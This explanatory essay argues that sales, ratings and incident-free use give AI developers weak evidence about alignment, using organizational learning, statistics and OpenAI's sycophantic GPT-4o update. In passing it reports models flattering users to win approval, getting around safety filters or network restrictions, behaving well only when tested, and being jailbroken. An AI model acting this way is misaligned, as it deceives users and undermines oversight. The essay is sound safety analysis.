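# When commercial success misleads AI developers about the safety of their products

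## How do organizations learn the wrong lesson from success?

Organizational learning occurs when companies, public agencies and other bodies change how they work in response to their results. An aircraft factory learns in this sense when its costs fall as it builds more planes, and so does a software company that keeps a feature because customers use it. Researchers have studied this process since the 1930s, including cases in which an organization gets a good result but draws the wrong conclusion about what produced it.

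Companies that build AI models are vulnerable to this mistake. They learn quickly and in great detail what their customers like, but information about whether their safety methods work is slower, scarcer and harder to interpret. They can easily come to treat good sales as evidence that those methods work.

### How a chat model gets its behavior

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude is first trained on a very large collection of writing to continue text. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model a great deal of knowledge but no settled way of behaving as an assistant. It learns that in a later stage called post-training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company begins post-training by training the model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes several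 responses to a prompt, the developers' system rates each one, and training makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

The ratings come from what developers call reward signals. OpenAI combines several and gives each a weight. Some measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, or consistent with the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. Another measures whether users like the answer. The signals and their weights shape the model's final behavior, and OpenAI says choosing the right mix is difficult.

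Human opinion has long been central to how developers train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses and pick the better one. Developers can then train a preference model to predict these choices and use it to score far more responses than people could read. An older explainer from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described RLHF as the industry standard. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data among the materials for the reinforcement learning of a recent model, Claude Opus 5. Such data are now one ingredient among several, since Anthropic also has Claude write training data based on a document of principles, according to the company's announcement *Claude's new constitution*. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ordinary users to teach the company's models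 how to apply its principles. A click that rates one model can therefore also help train the next.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including where nobody checks. A model that is courteous and accurate in conversation but cuts corners in a long programming job that no one reviews is not aligned in this sense. Post-training is the main tool for achieving alignment, but it is imprecise. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and character Anthropic wants its models to have. In it, the company concedes that training may unintentionally give a model mistaken beliefs or flawed values, and that its commercial incentive might affect which traits it brings out.

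The commercial signals a company sees from the market are adoption, revenue, repeat use and user ratings. Some arrive before launch through A/B tests, in which a company gives two versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. OpenAI runs these tests with a small number of users after a new version has passed its other checks, and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

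### Routines, feedback and targets

*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988), a review article, argued that organizations act mainly through routines. It defined routines broadly to include rules, procedures, strategies and technologies, as well as the shared beliefs that support them. People in an organization mostly match a known procedure to the situation rather than calculate the consequences of each choice. In an AI company, routines would include the recipe for weighting reward signals, the list of checks before a launch, and a general conviction that human ratings are a good guide to a model's character.

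It is useful that routines outlast the people who devised them, but Levitt and March noted that routines pass on the lessons of past experience without the experience itself. A newly hired engineer inherits the rule but cannot easily tell how good the evidence for it was. *From More to Better* (2026), a paper on experiments in the age of AI, describes a similar loss. Organizations often use an experiment to decide whether to launch something but fail to capture what else it could have taught them, because nobody wrote down the intent, the observations and the reasoning.

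Organizations change their routines in response to results, through trial and error and through search. In trial and error, an organization becomes more likely to use a routine again if it met a target while using it, and less likely if it missed. In search, it looks through alternative routines and adopts a better one when it finds it. Both mechanisms depend on judging whether a result was good, which organizations do by comparing it with a target. They distinguish success from failure much more sharply than they distinguish degrees of either. A company that beats its target narrowly and one that beats it fourfold both record a success, and much of the information in the figure is lost.

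This way of learning often works. The classic evidence comes from the manufacture of airframes, where labor costs fell with the total number built. If C₁ is the labor cost of the first airframe, the cost of the nth is roughly

Cₙ = C₁ × n^(−a)

where a is a constant. With a at 0.32, for example, every doubling of total output lowers the cost of an airframe by about a fifth. The same curve fits many products, firms and countries reasonably well, although the rate varies a good deal. Levitt and March accordingly insisted that organizations do learn, and that critics should compare learning with the real alternatives, such as planning or bargaining, which also produce mistakes.

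An airframe manufacturer, however, sees the cost of each plane soon after building it, and that cost is what it wants to reduce. A company that judges its alignment work by revenue has neither advantage, because the behavior it cares about may not appear for a long time and revenue doesn't measure that behavior.

### Superstitious learning

Levitt and March call it superstitious learning when people are convinced they have learned something but are wrong about how actions and outcomes are linked. It arises especially when whether the organization is judged to have succeeded or failed hardly depends on what it did.

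Very good times are the clearest case, because almost any working method then appears to succeed. Suppose demand in a market grows by 50 percent in a year, whatever any single supplier does. One supplier aims to grow by 20 percent, and its choice of working method can add or subtract at most 10 points. It will grow by between 40 and 60 percent, so it will meet its target whichever method it chooses. A method would have to reduce growth by more than 30 points for the supplier to miss its target. Levitt and March write that in such times "only exceptionally inappropriate routines" lead an organization to experience failure.

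Ordinary trial and error then makes the problem worse. After a good result, the firm becomes more likely to reuse whatever method it was using at the time. Demand is still growing, so it succeeds again. After a few rounds, the firm has a record of success with that method and almost no experience with any other. The successes are real, but a worse method would have produced a similar record. The method the firm commits to therefore depends mostly on early, fairly arbitrary choices. Two firms that started with opposite methods in the same booming market could each come to see its own history as proof that its method works.

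Low targets have the same effect as a boom, and so does euphoria that leads people to reinterpret a middling outcome as a good one. Firms can also learn the wrong lesson from failure. In very bad times no routine leads to success, so the firm keeps changing its methods in search of one that does. An AI company in that position might abandon a sound alignment method because it lost sales to a competitor that had cut its prices.

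In this account, managers can learn the wrong lesson without being careless or acting in bad faith. They watch results, draw inferences and adjust, as good managers are supposed to. Promotion adds to the effect. Firms promote managers for their performance, and those who reach the top gain a confidence that Levitt and March considered partly superstitious, because it leads them to overestimate their control over the risks their organizations face. Their review draws on case studies and theoretical models to show how the error can arise, but statistical research would be needed to establish how often firms make it.

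### Moving targets and rival readings

Firms adjust their targets as results change, but this does not reliably help them distinguish good methods from bad ones. Research commonly assumes that targets follow some kind of moving average of past results, and Levitt and March showed that the speed of adjustment creates problems. If the supplier in the example resets its target each year to the growth it has just achieved, it will land a little above or below the target almost by chance, and will praise or blame its methods for what is largely noise. If it adjusts very slowly, the target stays near 20 percent while the boom lasts and the firm keeps succeeding for years. If every firm aims at the industry average, some are likely to stay above it and others below. A target that follows past performance at a moderate distance produces enough failures to keep a firm experimenting, but the firm still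 cannot tell from them which of its methods was at fault.

Organizations can change the indicator they use to judge success, as well as the level of performance they count as success. Accounting definitions change, and so do the measures used to represent policy goals. An AI company risks gradually replacing "the model does what we intend" with "customers are satisfied" as its measure of success, perhaps because satisfaction is easier to measure. This can happen without anyone deciding that the two are the same.

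People within a firm also disagree about what a result means. Leaders tend to credit successes to their own actions and blame failures on other people or outside forces, while their internal opponents do the reverse. Supporters of a failed policy tend to conclude that the firm did not pursue it vigorously enough. New leaders judge past results more harshly than the leaders they replaced. After a year of strong growth at an AI company, one team might conclude that the product was well designed, another that the alignment method worked, and a skeptical researcher that the growth came only from a rising market.

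Such disagreement offers some protection. Levitt and March observed that people who opposed the chosen direction, or who feel no responsibility for it, restrain euphoria. They expected organizations to judge their results more negatively, or at least with more mixed feelings, than individuals judge theirs. The protection is weakest where the leadership is stable and the organization is tightly integrated.

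### What learning tends to overlook

Five years later, March and Daniel Levinthal argued in *The Myopia of Learning* (1993) that the habits that make learning effective also limit it. Organizations cope with a confusing world by dividing it among departments. A marketing department tries out marketing strategies, a production department tries out production strategies, and each judges its results as if it had no effect on the other. This makes causes easier to trace within a department but hides problems that cross departments. The resulting short-sightedness takes three forms.

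Organizational learning favors the near future because refining an existing method brings earlier and more certain returns than exploring a new one. Practice also improves performance with the familiar method, so a firm can fall into a competency trap, staying with an inferior method because it has never practiced the better one. When conditions change, its existing skills make it harder to adapt. A method that keeps a model well behaved while a person reads every answer may be inadequate for a model that works alone for hours, but the firm earns income from today's product first. Levinthal and March acknowledged that this preference reflects a hard constraint, since an organization must survive each short run to survive in the long run.

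Organizations also give too little weight to distant places, by which Levinthal and March meant effects on the larger system a firm belongs to. A firm that explores a new approach bears the cost and risk alone, while the benefits of success tend to spread to its competitors. Each firm therefore does best by letting others explore, but if they all do this, there is nothing left to copy. The same would apply to an expensive new way of aligning models that rivals could adopt. Customers can also weaken the feedback by adapting to a product's shortcomings, which gives the manufacturer less reason to fix them. People do this when they learn to double-check a chatbot's answers and keep paying for it.

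Organizations also tend to overlook failure as they learn. As people get better at a task, they fail less often, and their confidence grows faster than it should. They tend to credit their successes to ability and their failures to luck. Organizations then promote successful people, who on average have had better luck than they can expect in future, and these people decide how much risk to take.

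The problem is worse when disasters are rare, because people almost never experience one. Levinthal and March gave the example of nuclear safety, where most of the people involved are likely to come to overestimate their ability to keep a plant safe. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply similar reasoning to AI laboratories. They argue that when a model passes its tests and then runs in public without incident, developers treat this as validating both the model and the tests, and that each generation that passes without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards. They reason from three historical disasters, including the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and do not measure how strong the tendency is inside any AI company.

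Some people defend overconfidence, and Levinthal and March partly agree with them. Overconfidence keeps successful firms exploring when the rest of their experience would lead them to stick with what they know, and an industry or a society can benefit from risks that ruin most of the firms that take them. This argument is less reassuring when the losses fall on people outside the firm.

### An AI company reads its sales figures

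Suppose an AI company releases a model that writes much better code than its last one and was also aligned using a revised method. The company had hoped revenue would grow by 50 percent over the year, and revenue doubles.

Suppose revenue would double whether or not the revised method improved the model's behavior where nobody checks, because customers buy the model for its code. The revenue figure then gives the company no evidence about whether the method worked. But the company was using the method when it met its target, which is enough for trial-and-error learning to reinforce it. The managers who approved both changes take credit for both. The method becomes standard procedure for the next release, and new staff learn it as the way things are done. Anyone who proposes something different has to argue against an approach that appears to have worked. Three releases later, if models are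 still improving and demand is still rising, the company can point to an unbroken run of success.

The example is deliberately simplified. In practice, alignment does affect sales to some extent, because a model that ignores instructions or insults its users will lose customers, and a real company would learn something from that. The mistake is to treat good sales as evidence that the model also behaves well in ways customers never see.

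Capable people could easily make this inference, because the two kinds of improvement reach them together. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment, notes that gains in capability increasingly come from post-training, the same stage that shapes a model's behavior. Developers also change many things at once. OpenAI, for example, often tests many minor adjustments separately and then combines them into a single updated model. Levitt and March warned that learning from many small, frequent changes is likely to produce random drift, since each change alters the situation before anyone has understood the previous one. They recommended fewer, larger changes, and not several at once. A company whose competitors release a new model every few months would find this advice hard to follow.

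Capability and alignment can also improve together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on Claude Opus 5, describes the model as substantially stronger across the board than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, and it was also the company's most aligned model to date on an automated audit of behavior. Either improvement could explain strong sales of such a model, and only the audit gives separate evidence about alignment. The company's monitoring of its own internal use also found that, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs, the model attempted things such as getting around safety filters or network restrictions to finish the user's task. Sales figures would be unlikely to reveal this behavior, because a customer whose task gets finished has little reason to complain.

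Direct tests of this kind can also show a company that its methods work less well than it thought. Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training. The assessment found several problems, including harmful behavior by models acting as agents and greater susceptibility to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic concluded that its safety training needed to improve, but at first it did not know what was causing the failures or which fixes would also work in situations it had not tested. It later changed its training data, training environments and rewards, and reports substantially better alignment in its models since Claude Opus 4.5.

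## What can sales, satisfaction and trouble-free use show about safety?

A commercial result is evidence about safety only to the extent that a less safe product would have produced a different one. Adoption, revenue, repeat use and ratings differ in how much they show about safety because they have different causes.

### What drives each figure

Most people adopt an AI model before they have seen much of how it behaves. They try it because it does something useful, is cheap or free, colleagues talk about it, or their employer has bought it. Safety can still affect adoption through a company's reputation, and a large business customer may run its own tests before signing a contract.

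Revenue depends on price and volume as well as the number of customers. Many providers charge by the token, a unit of text roughly the length of a short word, so a model that writes longer answers can bring in more money from the same people. Long contracts also delay any loss of revenue, since a customer who signed for a year in January is still paying in December even if the model behaved badly in March.

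Repeat use is better evidence, because returning customers have used the product and would probably leave if it regularly wasted their time. But customers also stay out of habit, or because they have built their own software around one company's model. And if every available model has the same flaw, customers who object to it can't avoid it by switching.

Ratings are the most direct of these measures of a model's behavior, since people often rate a single response, but they also depend on what people expected. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) examined how reading a description of a language model before using it affected people's opinion of it. Different descriptions led to different impressions, and the gap persisted with use, although the descriptions did not affect the quality of what users and the model produced together. When impressions did change, it was because of the experience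 of using the model, not the quality of the output. The paper concludes that benchmarks, marketing and interfaces appear to shape impressions more than the differences in capability that users detect, particularly in open-ended tasks. If ratings are such a weak guide to capability, they are unlikely to be a better guide to alignment, because users see less of it.

### What a buyer can judge

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a search good before paying for it, as with the size of a table, and an experience good only after using it, as with a restaurant meal. They cannot judge a credence good even after using it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence good" and gave the example of removing an appendix. A patient who recovers well still does not know whether the organ was diseased,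 and finding out would take further, costly information.

*Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of a garage that replaces brake shoes too early. The new ones work just as they would have if the old ones had been faulty, so the driver doesn't notice that the replacement was early. Bad outcomes can be equally hard to interpret. A wisdom tooth may start to hurt even if it was in perfect condition at the last checkup, so the pain doesn't prove that the dentist missed something.

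An AI product has search, experience and credence qualities. A customer can compare subscription prices before buying, and can run a program the model wrote to see whether it works. Most customers can't tell whether the model also left a security hole in the program, or how it behaved in the parts of a long task that nobody reads, so for them these are credence qualities.

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) applies the idea of credence goods to AI providers' bills, which customers struggle to check. It notes that even highly regulated industries have exploited customers' inability to check, as when carmakers falsified emissions data. An AI company knows the true figure for a bill but may not know whether its model is aligned, so it can mislead itself as well as its customers about alignment.

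Whether a failure affects sales depends on whether the user notices it, how soon the harm comes, and whether the user or someone else suffers it. The table gives some invented examples.

| Failure | Does the user notice? | When does the harm come? | Who bears it? | Likely effect on sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses an ordinary request | Yes | At once | The user | Clear loss |
| Invents a court case for a legal brief | Only after checking | Within weeks | The user and a client | Some loss |
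| Praises a weak business plan | Rarely | After months | The user | Little, or a gain |
| Leaves a security hole in a program | Rarely | After months, if at all | The program's users | Little |
| Helps write a convincing scam message | Yes, and wants it | Within days | The person deceived | None, or a gain |

Companies get useful feedback from the market when a model refuses too many ordinary requests. Customers complain or leave within days, and the company can see whether a correction brings them back. But a user who has a model write a scam message would not complain even with perfect information, because the model did what the user wanted and the victim is not a customer.

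Users also miss many failures that hurt them directly, and may even approve of responses that harm them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by the consultancy EY which found that fewer than a third of users regularly verify AI-generated content. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) asked people about manipulative chatbot behavior and found that a few let it go unchallenged because they doubted their own judgment or trusted the system too much. One participant, who knew very little about AI, said they would believe a chatbot that told them, without any real evidence, that they were in the top 1 to 2 percent.

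A product's design can change how many errors its users catch. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in an experiment with 308 people that participants relied more on a model's answers, right or wrong, when the model explained them. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanations were inconsistent. A developer could therefore receive fewer complaints after a redesign even though the model makes as many mistakes as before.

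### When good sales were likely anyway

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change someone's mind. It compares the probability of the result if a claim is true with its probability if the claim is false:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if true) / P(result if false)

Suppose a company thinks it equally likely that its alignment method is sound and that the method has a flaw customers cannot see. Strong sales have a probability of 0.8 if the method is sound and 0.75 if it is flawed, since a hidden flaw occasionally comes to light and drives customers away. Sales turn out to be strong. The probability that the method is sound is now

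0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.516

or about 52 percent. The company has learned something, but very little. In the kind of boom that Levitt and March described, where almost any method succeeds, both probabilities would be close to 1 and it would learn even less.

Now suppose the company runs a test that sound methods pass 90 percent of the time and flawed ones 10 percent of the time. If the method passes, the same calculation gives

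0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

or 90 percent. It would take about 34 strong sales results to raise the company's confidence that far, and each would have to be independent of the others. Successive quarters in one growing market are not, because the same demand lies behind all of them.

Sales are informative about flaws that customers notice and dislike, such as a product ignoring their instructions. If the flaw in the example were of this kind, the probability of strong sales with a flawed method might be only 0.2. Strong sales would then raise the probability that the method is sound from 50 to 80 percent.

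These figures are invented, and a real test may be much weaker than the one in the example. If a flawed model recognized the test and behaved well during it, flawed methods might pass 60 percent of the time. A pass would then raise the company's confidence only to 60 percent. A company therefore needs to know how often flawed models pass a test before relying on it. It might find out by building models with known flaws and testing them.

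### What a record without harm is worth

A company might instead point to a long period of use without a serious incident. Statisticians have a simple way to calculate what such a record can establish. Suppose each use of a product causes a certain harm with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of no harm in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 percent:

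(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the rate of harm is about 3/n after n uses without a harm. If the true rate were higher, a record with no harms would occur less than one time in 20.

When some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths, or even no complications, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They considered it suitable for more than 30 cases. A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without a disaster can conclude that the risk is probably below 1 percent, which may still be too high for a routine procedure.

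AI companies have far more uses to count than surgeons do, and a popular model can quickly reach a million. A million uses without a harm give an upper limit of 3 harms per million uses. How reassuring that limit is depends on the harm. Few people would worry about three bad recipes per million uses, but three cases of effective help with a lethal weapon would be alarming.

The calculation assumes that someone notices every harm. Let d be the share of harms that people notice and report to the company. The probability that a use leads to a reported harm is then p × d, so a record without reports only limits that product:

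p × d ≈ 3/n, and therefore p ≈ 3/(nd)

With a million uses, the upper limit is 3 harms per million if d = 1 and 300 per million if d = 0.01. If a million uses included 300 harms, each with a 1 percent chance of coming to light, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that the company heard of none of them.

The company cannot work out d from its complaints, because it would also need to count the harms nobody reported. It can instead have reviewers check a random sample of uses. If they examine 10,000 uses closely enough to catch any harm and find none, the upper limit is again 3 in 10,000. This is the same limit that a million uses without complaints would give at d = 0.01, and the sample can also reveal harms to people who would never have complained. Even careful reviewers would miss some harms. A security hole may look like ordinary code, and a habit of relying on a chatbot for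 every decision may take months to form and not show in any single conversation.

Records can also mislead when they omit the type of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. The paper shows that a log which doesn't distinguish the two can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use it cautiously. A count of thumbs-down clicks has the same weakness, since a user annoyed by a needless refusal and a user who received dangerous advice may click the same button.

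The rule of three also assumes that the uses are independent and that they represent future use. A million requests for help with email are weak evidence of how a model will handle a company's bank account. A million copies of one model also share a single design, so their failures may not be independent. If the design has a flaw that only a particular kind of request triggers, the flaw will cause no failures until people start making that request, and then many copies may fail at once.

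### When the model or its work changes

Software can be reliable in one setting and unreliable in another. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a review of what testing can establish, that the reliability of an operating system differs greatly from one site to the next. They wrote that engineers had no way to measure how demanding an environment was for software, and so could not use its record in one setting to calculate its reliability in a new one.

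Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, describe how the builders of the Ariane 5 rocket reused a complete navigation subsystem from Ariane 4 and reduced testing because of the earlier rocket's record. The software did not protect against very large values of one measurement, which its designers had thought physically impossible or well outside the expected range. On its first flight, in 1996, Ariane 5 accelerated sideways faster than Ariane 4 had, the value became too large, and both the main and backup computers crashed. The autopilot then treated their diagnostic output as flight data.

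Even a favorable change in conditions reduces the value of earlier experience. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculated how much a self-driving car's winter record could support a claim about its safety in summer. The car stayed the same, difficult situations were less common in summer, and the assessor was 90 percent confident that summer driving was no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 winter situations without a failure were worth about 120 summer ones, and additional winter driving added less and less. With 200 failure-free summer situations already on record, adding 1,000 winter ones raised the assessor's confidence only from about 84 to 90 percent. These figures depend on the assumptions and on a deliberately cautious method, but they show how an assessor could give old evidence partial weight instead of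 counting it in full or discarding it.

A new AI model is usually a harder case because both the product and its use change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues left changes to the system itself for future work. When a model becomes more capable, people give it longer tasks and more access to their files and accounts, and they may review less of what it does. The old record then covers easier work by a different model, and people may now notice a smaller share of the harms.

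Retraining a model to correct one fault can introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini considered this problem for conventional software, where most statistical models assumed that repairs worked. The only way they could see to gain high confidence in a repair was to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure.

### How much testing very reliable software needs

Littlewood and Strigini were mainly concerned with systems that almost never fail, such as aircraft controls with a required failure rate below one in a billion per hour. They asked what an observer with no earlier opinion about a program could conclude from t₀ hours of operation without failure. Under standard assumptions, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

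t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Without strong earlier evidence, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only a 10 percent chance of running for another 9,000. For even odds of a billion more hours without failure, an observer would need to have already seen a billion. Strong earlier evidence could reduce the hours needed, but if the test is short, the confidence has to come almost entirely from that evidence.

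Finding and fixing faults becomes slower as a program improves, because the faults that cause frequent failures come to light first. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, from 6,380 units to 74,364. The estimated average running time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 of the same units. Littlewood and Strigini also cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

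In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Such software fails on average once in about ten billion hours. Testers running a single copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli noted that the systems they had in mind cost too much for testers to run more than ten copies, except in rare cases.

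Consumer AI does not face that limit. A hundred million people using an assistant for an hour a day would accumulate ten billion hours in 100 days. In principle, this is a strong argument for learning from widespread use, since no laboratory could reproduce so much varied experience. But it holds only if the model stays the same for those 100 days and the company finds out about its failures. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, made a similar point when they revisited their paper almost two decades later. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but other doubts then mattered more, such as whether the mechanism that judged the results could be completely trusted.

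Their original paper also dealt with confidence in a method of development, as opposed to a single product. Suppose a method has succeeded every time in n projects, and nobody had any earlier reason to think it good or bad. The probability that it will succeed next time is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

The formula gives an 80 percent chance of success after three successes and about 92 percent after ten. Littlewood and Strigini thought it was probably optimistic, because it assumes the next project is similar to the earlier ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software projects. An AI company that had built three aligned models would therefore have substantial doubt about a fourth. If it knew only that the three models had sold well, it could not use the formula, because it would not know whether any of them was aligned.

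### What engineers require before they call a component proven

Safety engineers sometimes call a component "proven in use", arguing that it is safe because it has already worked for a long time. IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, defines the term strictly, and popularity and customer satisfaction are not part of the definition. According to *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), engineers must show that dangerous built-in faults are so unlikely that every safety function using the component reaches its required level of safety.

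*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) lists the limits that the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 sets on the rate of incidents. They range from 1,000 per billion hours at the least demanding safety level to one per billion hours at the most demanding. By the rule of three, it would take three billion hours without an incident to support the strictest limit with 95 percent confidence.

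A large number of hours is not enough. According to Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, the user of such an argument must also show that:

- people have detected and recorded every failure;
- the probability of failure has stayed constant;
- the software's response depends only on its current input, with nothing left over from earlier runs;
- future inputs will occur with exactly the same frequencies as past ones.

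Software with a hidden maintenance mode illustrates the last condition. A rare combination of inputs switches the mode on, and the software stops doing its normal job. The supplier's records might contain no example of this, because nobody used that mode in ordinary operation. If the combination occurs now and then in a customer's new application, the software will fail despite its perfect record.

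Ladkin and Littlewood also describe a case in which developers assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer and the program soon stopped working as intended. Years of normal operation would not have revealed the dependency if the signal had always been available.

Engineers disagree about how strict the conditions should be. Schäbe and Braband accept statistical assumptions that are plausible and hold approximately, and they ask for similar environments, whereas Ladkin and Littlewood insist on identical inputs. But Schäbe and Braband also require complete records of failures and of time in use, and they say that a component usually counts as a different one after a bug fix. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) accepts proven-in-use arguments for machine learning if the software and the chip are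 exactly the same and there is a long record, for example a year or more.

Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, invented a case that shows why similarity to past use can be hard to judge. A supplier has 100 temperature sensors in the field, with more than half a million hours of operation and no dangerous failures. That is more than the 300,000 hours needed to claim, with 95 percent confidence, fewer than one failure per 100,000 hours. The supplier then fits a slightly different chip and sells the sensor to a plant where extreme heat occurs every day. The old plants shut down after each such episode, which reset the software. In the new plant the software keeps running, a small area of memory overflows, and the sensor fails about every two weeks. Both the heat and the new chip are within the specification.

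Measuring reliability can still be useful despite these strict conditions. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini objected when others cited their work to justify certifying software without any figures. They wanted engineers to state how much confidence the evidence supported, even when the answer was uncomfortable.

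An AI company could meet some of these conditions for a narrow product. It could keep one version of a customer-service model unchanged for a year, limit it to certain kinds of questions, and have reviewers check a random sample of its conversations. The record would then support a fairly precise claim about that model in that job. The company would have to collect most of that evidence again if it switched to a more capable model and let that model issue refunds without supervision.

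## What happened when OpenAI trusted its user tests in April 2025?

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after users in a trial had responded well to it. Within four days, the company was removing the update because the model had become too sycophantic. It told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of truth or their interests, from silly flattery to agreement with delusions.

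OpenAI published a short explanation on April 29 and a much fuller one on May 2. In November, a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

### Counting the users who came back

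In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT and oversaw the April update, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the decision was controversial because colleagues asked why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. A company spokeswoman defended the measure, saying that return visits show people find ChatGPT useful.

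That is often true, but people also return to a chatbot that flatters them. In an earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the participants who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more. Either way, a high return rate did not mean users were doing well.

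User preferences had shaped GPT-4o long before April. Researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on their choices, according to people involved in the training cited in *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. People inside the company credited the model with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

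### How a new reward weakened an old one

The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considered the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed the model's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

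A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan and the model writes one candid response and one flattering one. Training gives each response a total reward of

(1 − w) × primary score + w × user-approval score

where w is the share of the weight that goes to user approval. The scores below are invented.

| Response | Primary score | User-approval score | Reward at w = 0 | Reward at w = 0.2 | Reward at w = 0.4 |
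|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The candid response wins until w reaches about 0.29, after which the flattering one wins. If two changes each moved 0.2 of the weight to user approval, engineers who tested either change alone would still see the candid response ahead. With both in place, training would favor flattery, even though the primary score had not changed.

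OpenAI has not published the real weights. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025), a researcher who writes about post-training, inferred that the company had trained a model to predict users' clicks and that this predictor was too easy to exploit. A standard preference model learns from pairs of responses, whereas a click rates only one. Lambert also wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up, since it is much easier to see why a frustrated user would click thumbs-down. He quoted the AI researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the response. A user who has just described their own business plan, for example, is biased when rating a response that praises it.

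Other causes may have contributed. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites an OpenAI model designer who said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. A system message, or system prompt, is standing instructions the company gives the model before a conversation begins.

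### What the review could stop

Before a launch, according to OpenAI, a candidate model went through several kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations put fixed sets of prompts to the model and scored its math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness.
- In spot checks, which staff called "vibe checks," experienced model designers talked with the model and judged whether it felt helpful and respectful.
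- Safety evaluations tested mainly whether a malicious user could do direct harm with the model, and also how it answered questions on subjects such as suicide and health.
- A/B tests with a small number of users came last.

For its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product, the company also had people attack the system to find weaknesses.

OpenAI described only the safety evaluations as blocking, meaning that a bad result could stop a launch. It had begun to test for hallucination (inventing facts) and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to hold a model back. A model could flatter someone who sincerely wanted an opinion on a business plan and still pass the safety evaluations, because that person is not a malicious user.

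None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. This was strange, because OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec that its models should not be sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries noted that Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022 and that OpenAI was preparing one.

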